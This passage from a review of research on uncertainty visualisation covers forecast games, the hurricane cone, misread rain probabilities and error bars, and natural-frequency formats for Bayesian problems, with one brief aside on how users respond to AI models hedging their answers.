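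The payoffs rewarded participants for reaching the stop shortly before the bus and penalized them for missing it. In one of three scenarios, participants earned 8 coins for each minute before they went to the stop, lost 14 for each minute of waiting, and earned 14 for each minute at their destination. Going a minute later therefore gained them 22 coins if they still caught the bus. If they missed it, they waited about half an hour for the next one, which cost them at least 420 coins.

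Fernandes and colleagues reported that people generally made better decisions with uncertainty displays than with only a predicted time, and that dotplots and cumulative curves worked best. With 50-dot plots, half of the decisions earned more than 95% of the optimum, and about 80% earned more than 90%.

Wu and colleagues calculated what someone could earn without looking at the display. A person who goes to the stop at the same well-chosen minute every time earns 92.1%, 90.1% or 96.4% of the optimum, depending on the scenario. These baselines make a score of 95% less impressive.

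| Scenario | Best fixed choice, as a share of the optimum | Value of information captured by a decision at 95% of the optimum | Extra pay for an ideal reader of the display |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.1% | 37% | 3% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 50% | 7% |
| 3 | 96.4% | none (below the fixed choice) | 2% |

A score expressed as a percentage of the optimum also depends on how many coins players receive regardless of skill. If the first scenario had paid everyone 10,000 extra coins per decision, the fixed choice would have earned 99% of the optimum with no change in anyone's decisions. Measuring scores on a scale from the fixed choice's earnings to the optimum removes this effect, because the extra coins raise both ends equally.

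The baseline assumes an ideal player who always chooses the single best minute, but participants did not know in advance which minute that was. They could have learned roughly what worked over 40 rounds, though someone who ignored the displays from the start would probably have earned less than the baseline. Wu and colleagues therefore use it to measure how much a display could add, and don't claim that it predicts how inattentive people score. The baseline also shows that participants had little reason to study the display, since even reading it perfectly would raise their pay by only 2% to 7%. A simple fix is to subtract a fixed sum from everyone's pay, so that a larger share of the total depends on the display.

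The participants used the displays, and their average earnings were above the fixed choice in every case but one. Interval readers in the third scenario fell slightly below it. Wu and colleagues also calculated how much someone who knew the participants' habits could have earned from their answers. In the first scenario, the answers contained more than 80% of the value of the information for every display. In the other two, they contained more than 60%, except for people who saw only a predicted time in the second scenario, whose answers contained 47%. Most of the loss came from choosing the wrong minute after taking in the forecast, and interval readers had the most trouble with this.

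The ranking of displays also changed. The 50-dot plot, first in the original analysis, came fourth, fourth and eighth in the three scenarios, and a line of text came first in each. The method may explain part of the change, because Wu and colleagues averaged over all rounds, while the original ranking used only the last one. They also could not reproduce the original payoffs exactly. It is therefore less certain that any one display is better than the others than that most of them worked.

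The group that saw only a predicted time was also an odd comparison, because in principle it had all the information. Every forecast in the experiment had a different average, so an ideal reader who knew the full set of forecasts could work out the whole distribution from the predicted time alone. This would be very hard, and no real rider would do it.

### What players pay for a forecast

In *Understanding the value of a forecast using an online game* (Yiannakoulias and Slavik, 2026), players decide each turn whether to buy a forecast. A player has eight crops, worth $100 to $300 each, and eight fields. A crop that succeeds pays its value, and one that fails costs half its value. The forecast shows the chance of success in every field, which the player otherwise doesn't know. The computer gives each player a random price for the forecast, between $1 and $100, that stays the same every turn.

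Planting a crop that is worth V and succeeds with probability p earns pV − (1 − p)V/2 on average, or V(3p − 1)/2, which is positive when p is above one third. Without a forecast, a player who assumes p is one half earns V/4 by planting. With a forecast, she plants only when p is above one third. If all values of p are equally likely, she plants two-thirds of the time, with an average p of two-thirds, and earns V/3 overall. The forecast is therefore worth V/12 for each crop. At the start the crops are worth $1,450 in total, so the forecast is worth $121, more than any player's price. When only three $100 crops remain, it is worth $25.

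Players did not play perfectly, but their decisions generally raised their scores. Some paid too much for forecasts and others passed up good ones, though their behaviour suggested they roughly understood what a forecast was worth. The researchers recruited players through social media posts and a website, so the players were few and similar to one another.

The V/12 rule probably makes players look worse than they were. A forecast also shows which field is best for the most valuable crop, and the rule leaves this out. Suppose only lentils, worth $300, and corn, worth $100, remain for two fields. The rule values the forecast at $33. But a player who uses it to plant the lentils in the better field gains about $70 on that turn, so the rule would wrongly count paying $50 as overpaying.

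### How sure the forecaster is

Besides giving probabilities, a forecaster can state indirect uncertainty, which is doubt about the quality of the evidence. Padilla, Powell and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertain About Uncertainty*, tested whether people can use both kinds of uncertainty at once. Participants decided whether to send aid to alpaca farmers in Peru, whose animals can die of cold. They saw a quantile dotplot of the night's low temperature, sometimes with a statement of the forecaster's confidence.

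Participants made more cautious decisions when the forecaster stated lower confidence. A second experiment also varied the spread of the dots in the dotplot. Participants used both sources of information, becoming more cautious when the spread was wider and when the stated confidence was low.

It is hard to say whether they were cautious enough, because people don't agree on how much uncertainty "low confidence" adds. Suppose the car park manager sees a standard deviation of 3 degrees, which gives a 4.78% chance of frost, and learns that the forecaster has low confidence. If she takes this to mean that the true standard deviation is nearer 4 degrees, the chance becomes 10.56% and she should salt. But if the forecaster had already increased the standard deviation to allow for his doubts, she counts them twice. Critics raised the same objection to Ellsberg's cautious decision-maker.

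Fygenson and colleagues tested the effect of stated confidence in three power-line experiments. In the first, each person saw 36 charts, some with a statement under them that the forecasters had high or low confidence. These statements changed people's decisions. The later experiments replaced the text with icons or changed the interval's colour, transparency or blur, and several of these designs had much the same effect as the text.

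The experimenters matched the outcomes to the percentages in the charts, and the stated confidence did not affect the payoffs. With a 25% chance of high wind, leaving the line on was 2 cents better on average than shutting it down, however confident the forecasters were. People who shut it down because they were unsure did worse on average, although the same reaction might be sensible in a real control room. The experiments show that people notice stated confidence and respond to it, but not that it improves their decisions.

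A stated range can also make people rely more on the best estimate. Gaertig and Simmons (2023) found that advisers may be more persuasive when they put confidence intervals around their numbers. A reader who follows an estimate more closely because it comes with an interval is treating the interval as a sign of a competent adviser, and may still not consider how far the outcome could fall from the estimate.

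The same difficulty arises when the forecaster is an AI model that states its confidence or hedges its wording. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, 80 of them correctly, and a user accepts 90% of the right answers and 90% of the wrong ones. After the model starts to hedge, she accepts only 70 answers. If she has become equally wary of all the answers, she accepts 56 right ones and 14 wrong ones, which is 16 fewer right answers and 4 fewer wrong answers than before. If the hedges help her tell right answers from wrong ones, she might accept 66 right answers and only 4 wrong ones. Her overall acceptance rate is the same in both cases, so researchers have to count right and wrong answers separately. They also have to give participants enough information to work out when to accept an answer, which most of the studies that Hullman and colleagues examined did not do.

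## Comprehension tests and surveys of displays in use

In most of the forecast and chart games, researchers explained the display before play began. People who see a chart in a newspaper or a forecast on television get much less help. The chart often omits the uncertainty, and when it includes a range, a small key may be the only explanation. Researchers have therefore counted how often published charts show uncertainty and asked people what they think such charts mean.

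### How often published charts show uncertainty

Hullman (2019), in *Why Authors Don't Visualize Uncertainty*, examined 612 charts from 121 articles that publishers such as *The Economist*, the Pew Foundation and the US Bureau of Labor Statistics put online in February 2019. Of these, 449 invited readers to draw conclusions beyond the data, as a poll does about a whole electorate. Only 14 of the 449, about 3%, showed uncertainty, even counting charts that conveyed it by plotting the raw data, so readers of the rest had no uncertainty information to discount.

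*Charting Scenarios* (Possin and Kinkeldey, 2025) examined about 900 articles published between January 2024 and April 2025 by 17 German- and English-language outlets. It found 75 charts that showed uncertainty, or about 8 per 100 articles, compared with about 12 per 100 in Hullman's sample. The difference is not clear evidence of a change, because the two samples cover different kinds of publisher and a single researcher did the newer count without a formal procedure.

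Charts made for teaching rarely show uncertainty either. *Maybe, Maybe Not* (2023), a survey of the field, reports a count in which 6 of 136 charts published for students to analyse showed it.

Hullman also surveyed 90 people who regularly make charts for others, and interviewed 13 influential designers and journalists. About three-quarters of the survey respondents had shown uncertainty at least once in the past year, but more than a third had done so in 10% or less of their charts. Nearly half had planned to include it in a chart and then left it out. Their most common reasons were that they didn't want to confuse or overwhelm viewers (62%), had no uncertainty information (47%), didn't know how to calculate it (26%) or didn't want to make the data look questionable (17%). Hullman recruited the respondents through Twitter, so people who care about uncertainty are probably over-represented.

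In the interviews, many described a chart as a way to deliver a message that analysts had already checked. On this view, a range adds work for the reader and casts doubt on a message the author believes is sound. One journalist said, sarcastically, that "we only show it when we want to conclude the opposite". Hullman objects that readers never see the checking, so they cannot judge how strong the message is. Some designers also feared putting a wrong number on the uncertainty. None of them mentioned that readers might assume even more precision if the estimate is shown with no uncertainty at all.

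Garro, Wisbar and colleagues heard similar reasons at a workshop they held in May 2025 with 11 data journalists from seven newsrooms in Germany and Switzerland (*How Data Journalists Visualize Uncertainty*, 2026). The participants described tight deadlines, small phone screens, and poll charts on which the bands around the smaller parties overlap so much that nobody can tell the lines apart. One team had chosen not to highlight overlapping ranges because it wanted readers to see that one party was ahead of another.

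That team's worry has some basis. Suppose a poll of 1,300 people puts one party at 30% and another at 27%. Each figure has a margin of error of about 2.5 points, so the ranges overlap, but the chance that the first party really leads is about 92% if sampling is the only source of error. A reader who sees the overlap and concludes that the parties are level is much further from the truth than one who sees only the two figures and is a little too confident in thinking the lead is certain.

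Few newsrooms test how readers understand their charts, and most rely on click rates and comments. Garro and Kinkeldey (2025), in *Uncertainty Visualization in Data Journalism*, put a short survey inside a pre-election article in the German magazine *Der Spiegel*, under a chart of party support with 95% confidence intervals. Of the 98 readers who answered, 67% found the uncertainty display useful. Only 45 explained their answer, and the researchers classed 13 of these comments as accurate, 19 as inaccurate and 13 as other remarks. The readers chose to take part, and some "inaccurate" comments were political complaints, such as the claim that the chart was meant to warn people off a small party. The study therefore gives no usable rate of misreading, but it suggests that many readers who call a range useful would struggle to explain it.

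### An interval taken for the day's high and low

In *The Advantages of Predictive Interval Forecasts for Non-Expert Users* (2013), Sonia Savelli and Sue Joslyn report a clearer misreading, which they found by accident. They gave people temperature forecasts with a bracket marking an 80% predictive interval, a range that should contain the actual temperature four times in five. The most likely temperature was in the middle of the bracket, and a prominent key defined each number. When asked for the most likely daytime high and night-time low, 36% of participants gave the upper end of the bracket as the high and the lower end as the low.

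These people had mistaken a display of uncertainty for a display of a definite quantity, which researchers call a *deterministic construal error*. They thought the bracket showed how much the temperature would change between day and night, a range that many weather websites display. Suppose the most likely low is 36°F and the interval runs from 32 to 40. A person who makes this error believes the temperature will fall to freezing tonight, although the chance of that is only 10%. She has misread the forecast as well as its uncertainty, so a single number would have informed her better.

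At first Savelli and Joslyn assumed that they had drawn the bracket badly. They tried many other versions, which *Visualizing Uncertainty for Non-Expert End Users* describes:

- a bracket with broken lines, and a bar with blurred, transparent ends, both of which chart experts recommend for conveying uncertainty
- a bracket turned around so that people would read the most likely temperature first
- a key placed inside the forecast, where people could hardly miss it
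- an added line that joined the real daytime high to the real night-time low
- a single temperature with a plus-or-minus figure for the expected error

People misidentified the high or low temperature with every graphic, even the plus-or-minus version, which showed only the correct temperature and required participants to add or subtract to get a wrong one. When the researchers gave the same information in text alone, 94% of participants identified the high and low correctly.

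Joslyn and Savelli explain the error as attribute substitution. The correct reading requires people to think about many possible temperatures and their likelihoods, while the mistaken one involves just one outcome. In their view, people settle on the easier reading before they notice the other, and past experience with high-and-low forecasts makes this more likely.

This explanation is plausible, but two of the researchers' own findings don't fit it well. People who added and subtracted to reach the wrong answer did not save effort on arithmetic, so the saving must lie in how they understood the forecast. The explanation also doesn't account for why text should protect people, since a definite temperature is easier to think about in either format. The researchers suggest that a picture makes a forecast seem more concrete, or that people who think they recognise a picture ignore the key. In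 a later experiment, though, the experimenter read the key aloud to everyone at the start and the errors did not decrease, so ignoring the key can't fully explain them. Participants did make the error less often after their first trial, which suggests that using the forecast helped more than hearing the key.

In *Probabilistic Interval Forecasts*, Grounds, Joslyn and Otsuka (2017) studied how individuals differ in reading such intervals. Some participants made the same error, and again it disappeared when the researchers left out the graphic. Differences in numerical skill and working memory explained only part of the error. Separately, when participants judged the chances of a temperature inside the interval and of one outside it, their two answers often added up to more than 100%. People who make this second error know that the forecast is uncertain, but the probabilities they give can't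 both be right.

Intervals still helped people in Savelli and Joslyn's experiments. Those who saw intervals were better at spotting unreliable forecasts, expected a narrower range of temperatures, and were more decisive than those who saw a single temperature. Like LeClerc's students, the people who saw a single number assumed the forecast was uncertain, but in this case they overestimated the uncertainty.

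### Questions that give the answer away

Joslyn and Savelli argue that most studies of uncertainty displays can't detect the deterministic construal error, because participants learn from the instructions or the question that the display shows uncertainty before they answer anything. In the player game, for example, participants must estimate how many times in 100 a team will score more with a new player, so they are unlikely to conclude that the curves show definite scores. The accuracy measured in such experiments applies to readers who already know that the chart shows uncertainty, and newspaper readers may do worse.

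To detect a misreading, a researcher has to start with an open question about what the display means, or ask for a definite quantity such as tonight's low. Each participant should see only one format, because a clear display can teach them how to read an unclear one. Studies in which everyone rates several charts therefore tend to hide misreadings.

Mason, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Colour Blinded by the Noise*, also worry about explicit questions, because a wrong answer can come from failing to see the pattern, weak statistical knowledge, mental overload or prior beliefs, and the researcher can't tell which. Their participants instead look for a number hidden in a map, as in a colour-blindness test. The uncertainty in the data should make the number hard to see when the difference behind it is too weak to trust. Maps that filled each region with random samples from its distribution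 hid such weak patterns, but maps that gave uncertainty its own dimension of colour did not.

The test is designed to remove the need for statistical knowledge. It also removes titles, scales and references to weather, so participants cannot mistake a probability for an amount of rain. It measures whether people can see noise, but not how often they misunderstand a display they can see clearly.

### The hurricane cone

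The best-known case outside the laboratory is the forecast cone that the US National Hurricane Center has published since 2002. Forecasters predict where a storm's centre will be at set times over the next five days. They draw a circle around each predicted position, just large enough to contain two-thirds of the Center's forecast errors for that lead time over the previous five years. The cone is the area these circles sweep out.

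The National Hurricane Center's *Products and Services Update for 2026 Hurricane Season* lists the radii of the circles that form the forecast cone. In the Atlantic, the radius is 39 nautical miles for a forecast one day ahead, 95 for three days and 200 for five. The cone widens because forecasts further ahead are less accurate. The Center uses the same circles for every Atlantic storm in the season, so the cone's width does not indicate a storm's size.

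Several studies have found that many people mistake the cone in hurricane forecasts for the extent of the storm and read the central line as its main path. Ruginski and colleagues (2016) showed people either a single predicted path or one of several uncertainty displays, including versions of the cone and a set of possible paths. People who saw the uncertainty displays wrongly inferred that the storm's damage would increase over time, while people who saw the single path did not. Those who saw the uncertainty displays made the deterministic construal error, taking growing uncertainty about the storm's position for growth in the storm.

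A set of possible paths reduces the error because it has no outline that seems to swell, but it causes a smaller error of the same kind. Padilla and colleagues (2019) found that people expected more damage at a location if one of the lines crossed it, although the lines were chosen at random.

The cone's edge and centre line each mislead readers. Broad, Leiserowitz and colleagues (2007), in *Misinterpretations of the "Cone of Uncertainty" in Florida*, examined the 2004 season using interviews with officials and media figures, Florida newspapers, and 962 public comments on the graphic. People who lived away from the line, or just outside the cone, apparently concluded that they were safe. But the centre of a storm should lie outside the circle for any given time one time in three, and dangerous wind and water reach well beyond the centre. Eosco (2010), in *General public interpretations of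 public and private sector designs*, reports that both emergency managers and the public around Punta Gorda and Port Charlotte misread the graphic during Hurricane Charley.

The Center has changed the design several times. According to *Cone of Uncertainty*, a literature review from the US weather and ocean agency NOAA, the Center offered a version without the centre line in 2007 and made it the default on its website in 2009. The 2026 version has one shading for all five days and marks wind watches and warnings inland as well as on the coast, so readers can see where officials expect danger without inferring it from the cone.

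In 2026 the Center is also trying out an experimental cone. It replaces the circles with ellipses, which treat errors in a storm's speed and direction separately, and sizes them to contain the storm's centre 90% of the time. If errors were equally large in all directions and followed bell curves, a 90% circle would be about 1.45 times as wide as a two-thirds circle. A larger cone would leave fewer people just outside it and falsely reassured, but it could make the storm look bigger to anyone who mistakes the cone for the storm.

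The Center reports strong support for the inland warnings in user feedback, and says that social science research recommended them. Such support is only weak evidence that people understand the warnings. In a study of climate graphics by Lorenz and colleagues (2015), people's sense of how well they understood a graphic was largely unrelated to how well they answered questions about it, but closely related to which graphic they preferred. Broad and colleagues had recommended that forecasters formally test graphics before release. Later, in *An Interdisciplinary Approach to Evaluate Public Comprehension of the "Cone of Uncertainty"*, Evans, Broad and colleagues held focus groups with Miami residents and used the results to write a survey for many more Floridians. Starting with focus groups can reveal misreadings that researchers would not have thought to ask about.

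### A 30% chance of rain

People also misread uncertainty when there is no picture. A 30% chance of rain tomorrow means that it rains on about 30% of days with such a forecast. Murphy and colleagues (1980) found that people often misunderstood this, and that they were confused more about the event the percentage referred to than about the percentage itself. When Fleischhut and colleagues (2020) offered German respondents several interpretations, most chose that it would rain either in 30% of the area or for 30% of the time.

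Reading a 30% chance of rain as rain over 30% of the region, or as rain for 30% of the day, turns possible rain into certain rain, but the two mistakes have different consequences. Someone who makes the first mistake and has no idea which part of the region will get wet should still put the chance of rain on her own garden at 30%, so the mistake does her no harm. Someone who makes the second thinks that an all-day garden party is certain to get wet. If a marquee costs £500 and rain without one would cost her £1,000, she hires it. If she had read the forecast correctly, she would have expected to lose £300 on average without the marquee, and would not have hired it.

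Even the second mistake is harmless for many everyday choices. Taylor, Dessai and Bruine de Bruin (2015) note in *Communicating uncertainty in seasonal and interannual climate forecasts in Europe* that people who make such errors can still sensibly take an umbrella when rain is likely. The researchers are more concerned about organisations that make large strategic decisions from climate forecasts.

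Replacing the number with a word would not solve the problem. In earlier studies, people took "likely" to mean anything from 50% to 99%, and interpretations of "possible" clustered around 5% and 55%. A reader of "rain is possible" knows that the forecast is uncertain but may misjudge the chance of rain by a factor of ten.

### Whether training protects

Wilson and colleagues (2019) showed professional weather forecasters a map whose colours gave the probability of more than 0.01 inch of rain, barely enough to wet the ground. A third of the forecasters took a deeper red to mean more rain. They would expect a downpour in an area with a 95% chance of drizzle and almost no rain in an area with a 30% chance of rain, even if that rain could come as a violent thunderstorm.

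Other specialists have made similar errors with official US climate outlooks. Gerst and colleagues (2020) asked experts from emergency management, agriculture, water and energy to explain a map on which grey marked a probability of near-normal temperatures. Almost half said that grey meant normal temperatures, leaving out the probability. Pagano and colleagues (2001) found that most emergency managers and water managers took a stronger colour to mean extremely high rainfall, when it meant a higher probability of a wetter season than usual.

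Colour probably leads to the mistake because most weather maps use it for amounts, such as degrees or inches. Warning scales add to the confusion by combining how likely an event is with how bad it would be. People also disagree about the order of the colours. In one study, 57.8% of participants ranked the colours of the former US terrorism alert system in an order that its designers had not intended. Forecasters have seen more maps of amounts than almost anyone, so their experience may strengthen the expectation that colour shows an amount.

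Researchers with statistical training also misread error bars. Belia and colleagues (2005) invited researchers who had published in psychology, neuroscience and medicine to adjust a figure on a website until two averages, each with an error bar, were just far enough apart for the difference to be statistically significant. Many of the 473 who responded did not properly distinguish bars that show a 95% confidence interval from bars that show one standard error, which are about half as long.

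When two independent groups have error bars of equal length, the standard error of the difference between their averages is √2 times that of each average. The difference therefore becomes significant at the usual 5% level when it reaches 1.96 × √2, or 2.77, times the standard error of each average.

| Type of bar | Length of each arm | Where the bars should be when the difference is just significant | p-value if the bars just touch |
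|---|---|---|---|
| 95% confidence interval | 1.96 standard errors | Overlapping by 1.15 standard errors | 0.006 |
| One standard error | 1 standard error | Separated by 0.77 standard errors | 0.16 |

Someone who accepts a difference only when the confidence intervals don't overlap will dismiss many real differences, as the reader of the poll did. Applying the same rule to standard error bars leads people to accept too many differences that are due to chance. The rule fails for both kinds of bar if the same people were in both groups, as in a before-and-after study, because the significance of the difference then depends on how closely each person's two scores are related. Many respondents also overlooked this.

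Economists can make the opposite error and be too confident when they read regression tables. Soyer and Hogarth (2012) asked 257 academic economists to judge likely outcomes for individual cases from the results of a regression, which fits a line relating one quantity to another. Many of those given the usual table of estimates judged outcomes to be far more predictable than they were, because they did not account for how widely individual cases scatter around the line.

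Suppose that each $1,000 a company spends on training adds an average of $1,000 to its profit after the cost of the training, with a standard error of $30. Suppose also that companies' results vary around the average for their level of spending with a standard deviation of $29,000. To be 95% sure of a gain, a company must spend about $48,000 (1.645 × 29,000). An economist who considers only the standard error would say that almost any amount is enough, since the estimated effect is more than thirty times its standard error.

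Adding graphs to the table did not make the economists' answers more accurate, but showing them only the graphs did. Savelli and Joslyn had found that people did better without a picture. The two results are compatible if the best format is the one whose most obvious reading is correct. The scatter is easy to see in a plot of individual companies, whereas a table draws attention to the effect and its standard error. The bracket in a weather forecast looks like a high and low temperature.

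Zhang and colleagues (2023) provide the strongest evidence about experts, from three experiments with medical professionals, data scientists and university faculty. Participants were randomly assigned to see charts of the same research findings that showed the uncertainty about the average, the variation between individual outcomes, or both. Those who saw only the uncertainty about the average tended to overestimate the treatment's effect, as lay participants in the boulder game did when they saw confidence intervals. Because the assignment was random, the difference can be attributed to the charts.

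Professionals may also lose confidence when a display shows uncertainty. Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026), in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, built a prototype that uses AI to forecast how many nurses a hospital ward will need on each shift over the next 30 days. Nurses and shift planners used versions of it while wearing eye-tracking glasses and thinking aloud. They often misinterpreted the 95% prediction intervals around the forecasts, and seeing the intervals made them less confident in their decisions.

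The lower confidence may be reasonable. The prototype assumes that each nurse provides 480 minutes of care per shift, so a forecast of 2,400 minutes calls for five nurses. If the interval runs from 1,920 to 2,880 minutes, the ward may need four to six, and a planner who sees that interval should be less sure that five is right. The researchers drew the intervals by hand to suit the tasks, so the study can't show whether the planners' confidence fell by a suitable amount. The planners' misinterpretations also make it doubtful that their confidence fell for the right reason.

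These studies show that trained people can still misread uncertainty displays. They don't show that training is useless, because hardly any gave experts and the public the same test. For example, the third of forecasters who misread a map and the 36% of lay people who misread a bracket saw different displays and answered different questions.

### From misreading to decisions

A survey can show how many people misread a display, but how much the mistake harms them depends on the decision they are making. Savelli and Joslyn report that misreading the bracket harmed participants' decisions about heat and freeze warnings. Yet they found no difference in decision quality between people who saw the bracket and people who saw text. The harm may have been limited to the first few forecasts, before participants had learned to use the bracket, or it may have been too small to affect the overall comparison.

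People can misread a display and still make the ideal choices. Suppose the car park manager sees an 80% interval for the low temperature every night and mistakes its lower end for the forecast low. She salts whenever that end is below zero, which happens when the chance of frost is above 10%. Her choices are ideal if salting is worthwhile only above that chance.

| Standard deviation | 80% interval | Her choice | Best choice in the original game | Best choice if salt costs $1,000 and a freeze $6,000 |
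|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 degrees | 2.4 to 7.6 | No salt | No salt | No salt |
| 3 degrees | 1.2 to 8.8 | No salt | No salt | No salt |
| 4 degrees | −0.1 to 10.1 | Salt | Salt | No salt |
| 5 degrees | −1.4 to 11.4 | Salt | Salt | No salt |

In the original game, where the threshold for salting is 9.1%, she matches an ideal reader on all four nights without knowing that the forecast is uncertain. With the other payoffs, the threshold is 16.7% and the same misreading costs her about $104 a night. She would get the same poor mark on a comprehension test in both cases. Similarly, Grounds and colleagues found that participants who overestimated the chances inside and outside the interval did not consistently make worse decisions.

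People's own reports about forecasts are a weaker guide still. Taylor and colleagues surveyed 50 representatives of European organisations interested in climate forecasts, most of them highly educated. Respondents rated the forecasts as more useful than understandable, and those who found a forecast easier to understand were no more likely to call it useful. More disagreed than agreed that they needed to know "what will happen not what might happen", but most wanted information in a form that made yes-or-no decisions easier. Taylor and colleagues did not test whether respondents read the forecasts correctly.

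Misreadings of the hurricane cone are hard to link to behaviour. Broad and colleagues do not claim that these misreadings caused anyone to stay or leave, because the graphic is only one of the things people consider. A family may stay because it misread the cone, or because it has no car, trusts its house or has heard no evacuation order. To separate these causes, researchers would have to ask people before the storm arrives what they think the cone means, then compare families in similar circumstances who read it differently.

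## Trials of formats, training and incentives

A remedy for discounting works only if it addresses the cause. If the car park manager never taps the screen to see the range, a clearer key won't help her, but an app that always shows the range might. If she mistakes the two ends of the range for the lows on two different nights, she needs a different display or an explanation. If she understands that the chance of frost is 10.56% and goes home anyway, she may need higher stakes or a rule for when to act. Researchers have tried remedies for all three problems, but most of the trials showed people the numbers from the start.

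### Showing the range by default, or on request

Forecasters can show uncertainty information to everyone, including people who don't look for it. *Anchors aweigh*, which the Bank of England published in 2026, reports a four-stage experiment with 1,600 people in the UK. It compared single-figure inflation forecasts with fan charts, which surround the central forecast with bands that widen for later dates. At first the single figure was marginally better at keeping people's expectations steady. Forecast errors then unsettled those expectations, especially errors that took inflation away from the Bank's target, but fan charts considerably reduced this effect. Like the stated chances of frost in LeClerc's game, a range that includes the actual outcome gives people less reason to stop believing the forecaster.

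The trial measured what inflation rate people expected and how uncertain they thought it was. Those outcomes matter to a central bank that wants to protect its reputation, but they don't show whether seeing a fan chart would help a household choose a better mortgage.

*Interaction Modulates Visual Interpretation and Trust in Uncertainty Visualizations* (Hu, Endert and Xiong, 2026) instead tested letting viewers control how much uncertainty they saw. Participants viewed humidity forecasts for two cities, shown with either confidence intervals or the separate predictions of several models. Those who could adjust the display trusted it more than those who saw a fixed one, and they predicted a larger difference between the cities. Their confidence did not reliably change. The larger predicted difference doesn't show that control helped them read the forecasts, because it is an improvement only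 if people would otherwise have predicted too small a difference. A control may also bring back the problem with the manager's app, because people who leave it on the lowest setting see little or no uncertainty.

### A screening result in percentages and in counts

The best-studied remedy is to change how the numbers are written. *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction* (Gigerenzer and Hoffrage, 1995) uses a problem about breast cancer screening. One percent of women screened at age 40 have breast cancer. A woman with cancer has an 80% chance of a positive mammogram, and a woman without it has a 9.6% chance. The task is to estimate how likely a woman who tests positive is to have cancer.

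With percentages, the calculation has three steps:

1. The chance that a woman has cancer and tests positive is 0.01 × 0.80 = 0.008.
2. The chance that she doesn't have cancer and tests positive is 0.99 × 0.096 = 0.095.
3. The chance that a woman who tests positive has cancer is 0.008 / (0.008 + 0.095), or about 7.8%.

The same facts can be stated as counts. Of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer, and 8 of those test positive. Of the other 990, 95 test positive. So 8 of the 103 women who test positive have cancer, which is again 7.8%.

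In an earlier study that Gigerenzer and Hoffrage cite, 95 of 100 physicians put the chance of cancer given a positive test between 70% and 80%. They had probably confused it with the chance of a positive test given cancer, a misreading that gives no weight to the base rate of 1%.

Counts of this kind are called *natural frequencies*. They make the problem easier because the reader only has to divide 8 by the sum of 8 and 95. She can ignore the base rate, since both counts come from the same 1,000 women and already reflect how rare cancer is. Counts from separate groups lose this advantage. If she reads that 800 of every 1,000 women with cancer test positive, and 96 of every 1,000 without it, the same calculation gives her 800 out of 896, or 89%, instead of about 8%.

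Gigerenzer and Hoffrage gave 15 such problems to 60 students in Salzburg, none of whom knew Bayes' rule. Each student saw every problem in two versions, a week apart. Students gave correct answers 16% of the time with percentages and 46% of the time with natural frequencies. A short version that gave only the two figures needed for the final division (such as 103 positive tests and 8 cases of cancer among them) raised these shares to 28% and 50%. In a second study, students did no better with percentages that described groups of women ("1% of women") than with percentages that described one woman.

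Hullman (2016), in *Why Evaluating Uncertainty Visualization is Error Prone*, warns that people can reach the right answer with a rule of thumb that uses only part of the information. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage guarded against this by counting a correct answer only if the student's written working followed Bayes' rule or a close shortcut.

Experts also benefit from natural frequencies. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1999) report that physicians reached the correct answer 46% of the time with this format, compared with about 10% of the time with percentages.

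### How many people still fail

McDowell and Jacobs (2017) combined 35 papers, with 9,611 participants in total, that compared percentages with natural frequencies. They estimated that 4% of people answer a single problem correctly with percentages and no other help, and 24% with natural frequencies. The natural-frequency figure could plausibly be from 13% to 40%, and it ranged from about 2% to 90% in individual experiments.

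| Condition | Correct with percentages | Correct with natural frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| One problem, no other help | 4% | 24% |
| Short version | 15% | 36% |
| Diagram added | 26% | 47% |
| People with lower numerical skill | 4% | 26% |
| People with higher numerical skill | 15% | 51% |
| No payment | 10% | 41% |
| Payment for correct answers | 21% | 64% |

(The last four rows come from separate analyses of fewer studies, so they are not comparable with the first three.)

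More than half of people still get the answer wrong when given both natural frequencies and a diagram. Diagrams also vary in how much they help. McDowell and Jacobs describe an experiment by Micallef and colleagues (2012) in which six kinds of diagram did only slightly better than natural frequencies in plain text.

Whether natural frequencies mainly help people who are good with numbers depends on how the benefit is measured. They raised the share of correct answers more among people with higher numerical skill (by 36 percentage points) than among the rest (by 22). But they raised the odds of a correct answer more among the rest (about ninefold) than among people with higher numerical skill (about sixfold).

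Weber, Binder and Krauss studied why so many people fail to solve problems stated in natural frequencies (in Mandel, Navarrete and colleagues, *Judgment and Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, 2019). Many participants converted the counts back into percentages, which made the calculation harder. They had probably learned at school to solve probability problems that way.

Psychologists also disagree about why counts help. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage think the mind evolved to learn from events as they occur, so that a doctor in a society without writing would remember 8 patients of one kind and 95 of the other. Their critics think counts help because they make it obvious that the 8 women are among the 103, and that any format which does this should work equally well. The two accounts make nearly the same predictions. McDowell and Jacobs found a few experiments that kept the structure of the counts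 but described chances for one person, such as 8 chances in 1,000. People solved 19% of those problems, compared with 40% in the versions that counted people. This favours Gigerenzer and Hoffrage, though it rests on few experiments.

In these trials people had to give a number, and a wrong number does not always lead to a wrong decision. Suppose a second scan is worthwhile if the chance of cancer is above 2%, and surgery if it is above 50%. A woman who thinks her chance is 80% and one who knows it is 7.8% should both have the scan. The first would also agree to surgery, so her error could seriously harm her.

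### Watching simulated outcomes

In *Experiencing simulated outcomes* (2010), Robin Hogarth and Emre Soyer let people watch simulated outcomes instead of calculating. Participants with different levels of statistical training answered seven well-known probability problems, with and without a simulator that produced one outcome after another. In a second experiment, people made investment decisions based on a regression. In both experiments, even people with no statistical training made accurate judgements after watching the outcomes, and many preferred watching them to reading a description.

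In the earlier example of companies that spend money on training, a company that spends $1,000 would lose money in about 49 of every 100 simulated runs, so the user can see that the spread matters without being told.

Learning a risk from a simulator takes longer than reading "8 out of 103", which takes a few seconds. Suppose a simulator shows women who have tested positive, one per second, and whether each has cancer. After 100 women, which takes less than two minutes, the user's estimate of the 7.8% will typically be off by about 2.7 points, which is accurate enough for most purposes. If the user stops after 20, there is about a 20% chance of having seen no cancer at all. To have a 95% chance of seeing an outcome that occurs once in 100 runs, the user has to watch 299 runs. Since people who sample for themselves usually stop early, a simulator for rare risks probably needs to run for a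 fixed number of outcomes.

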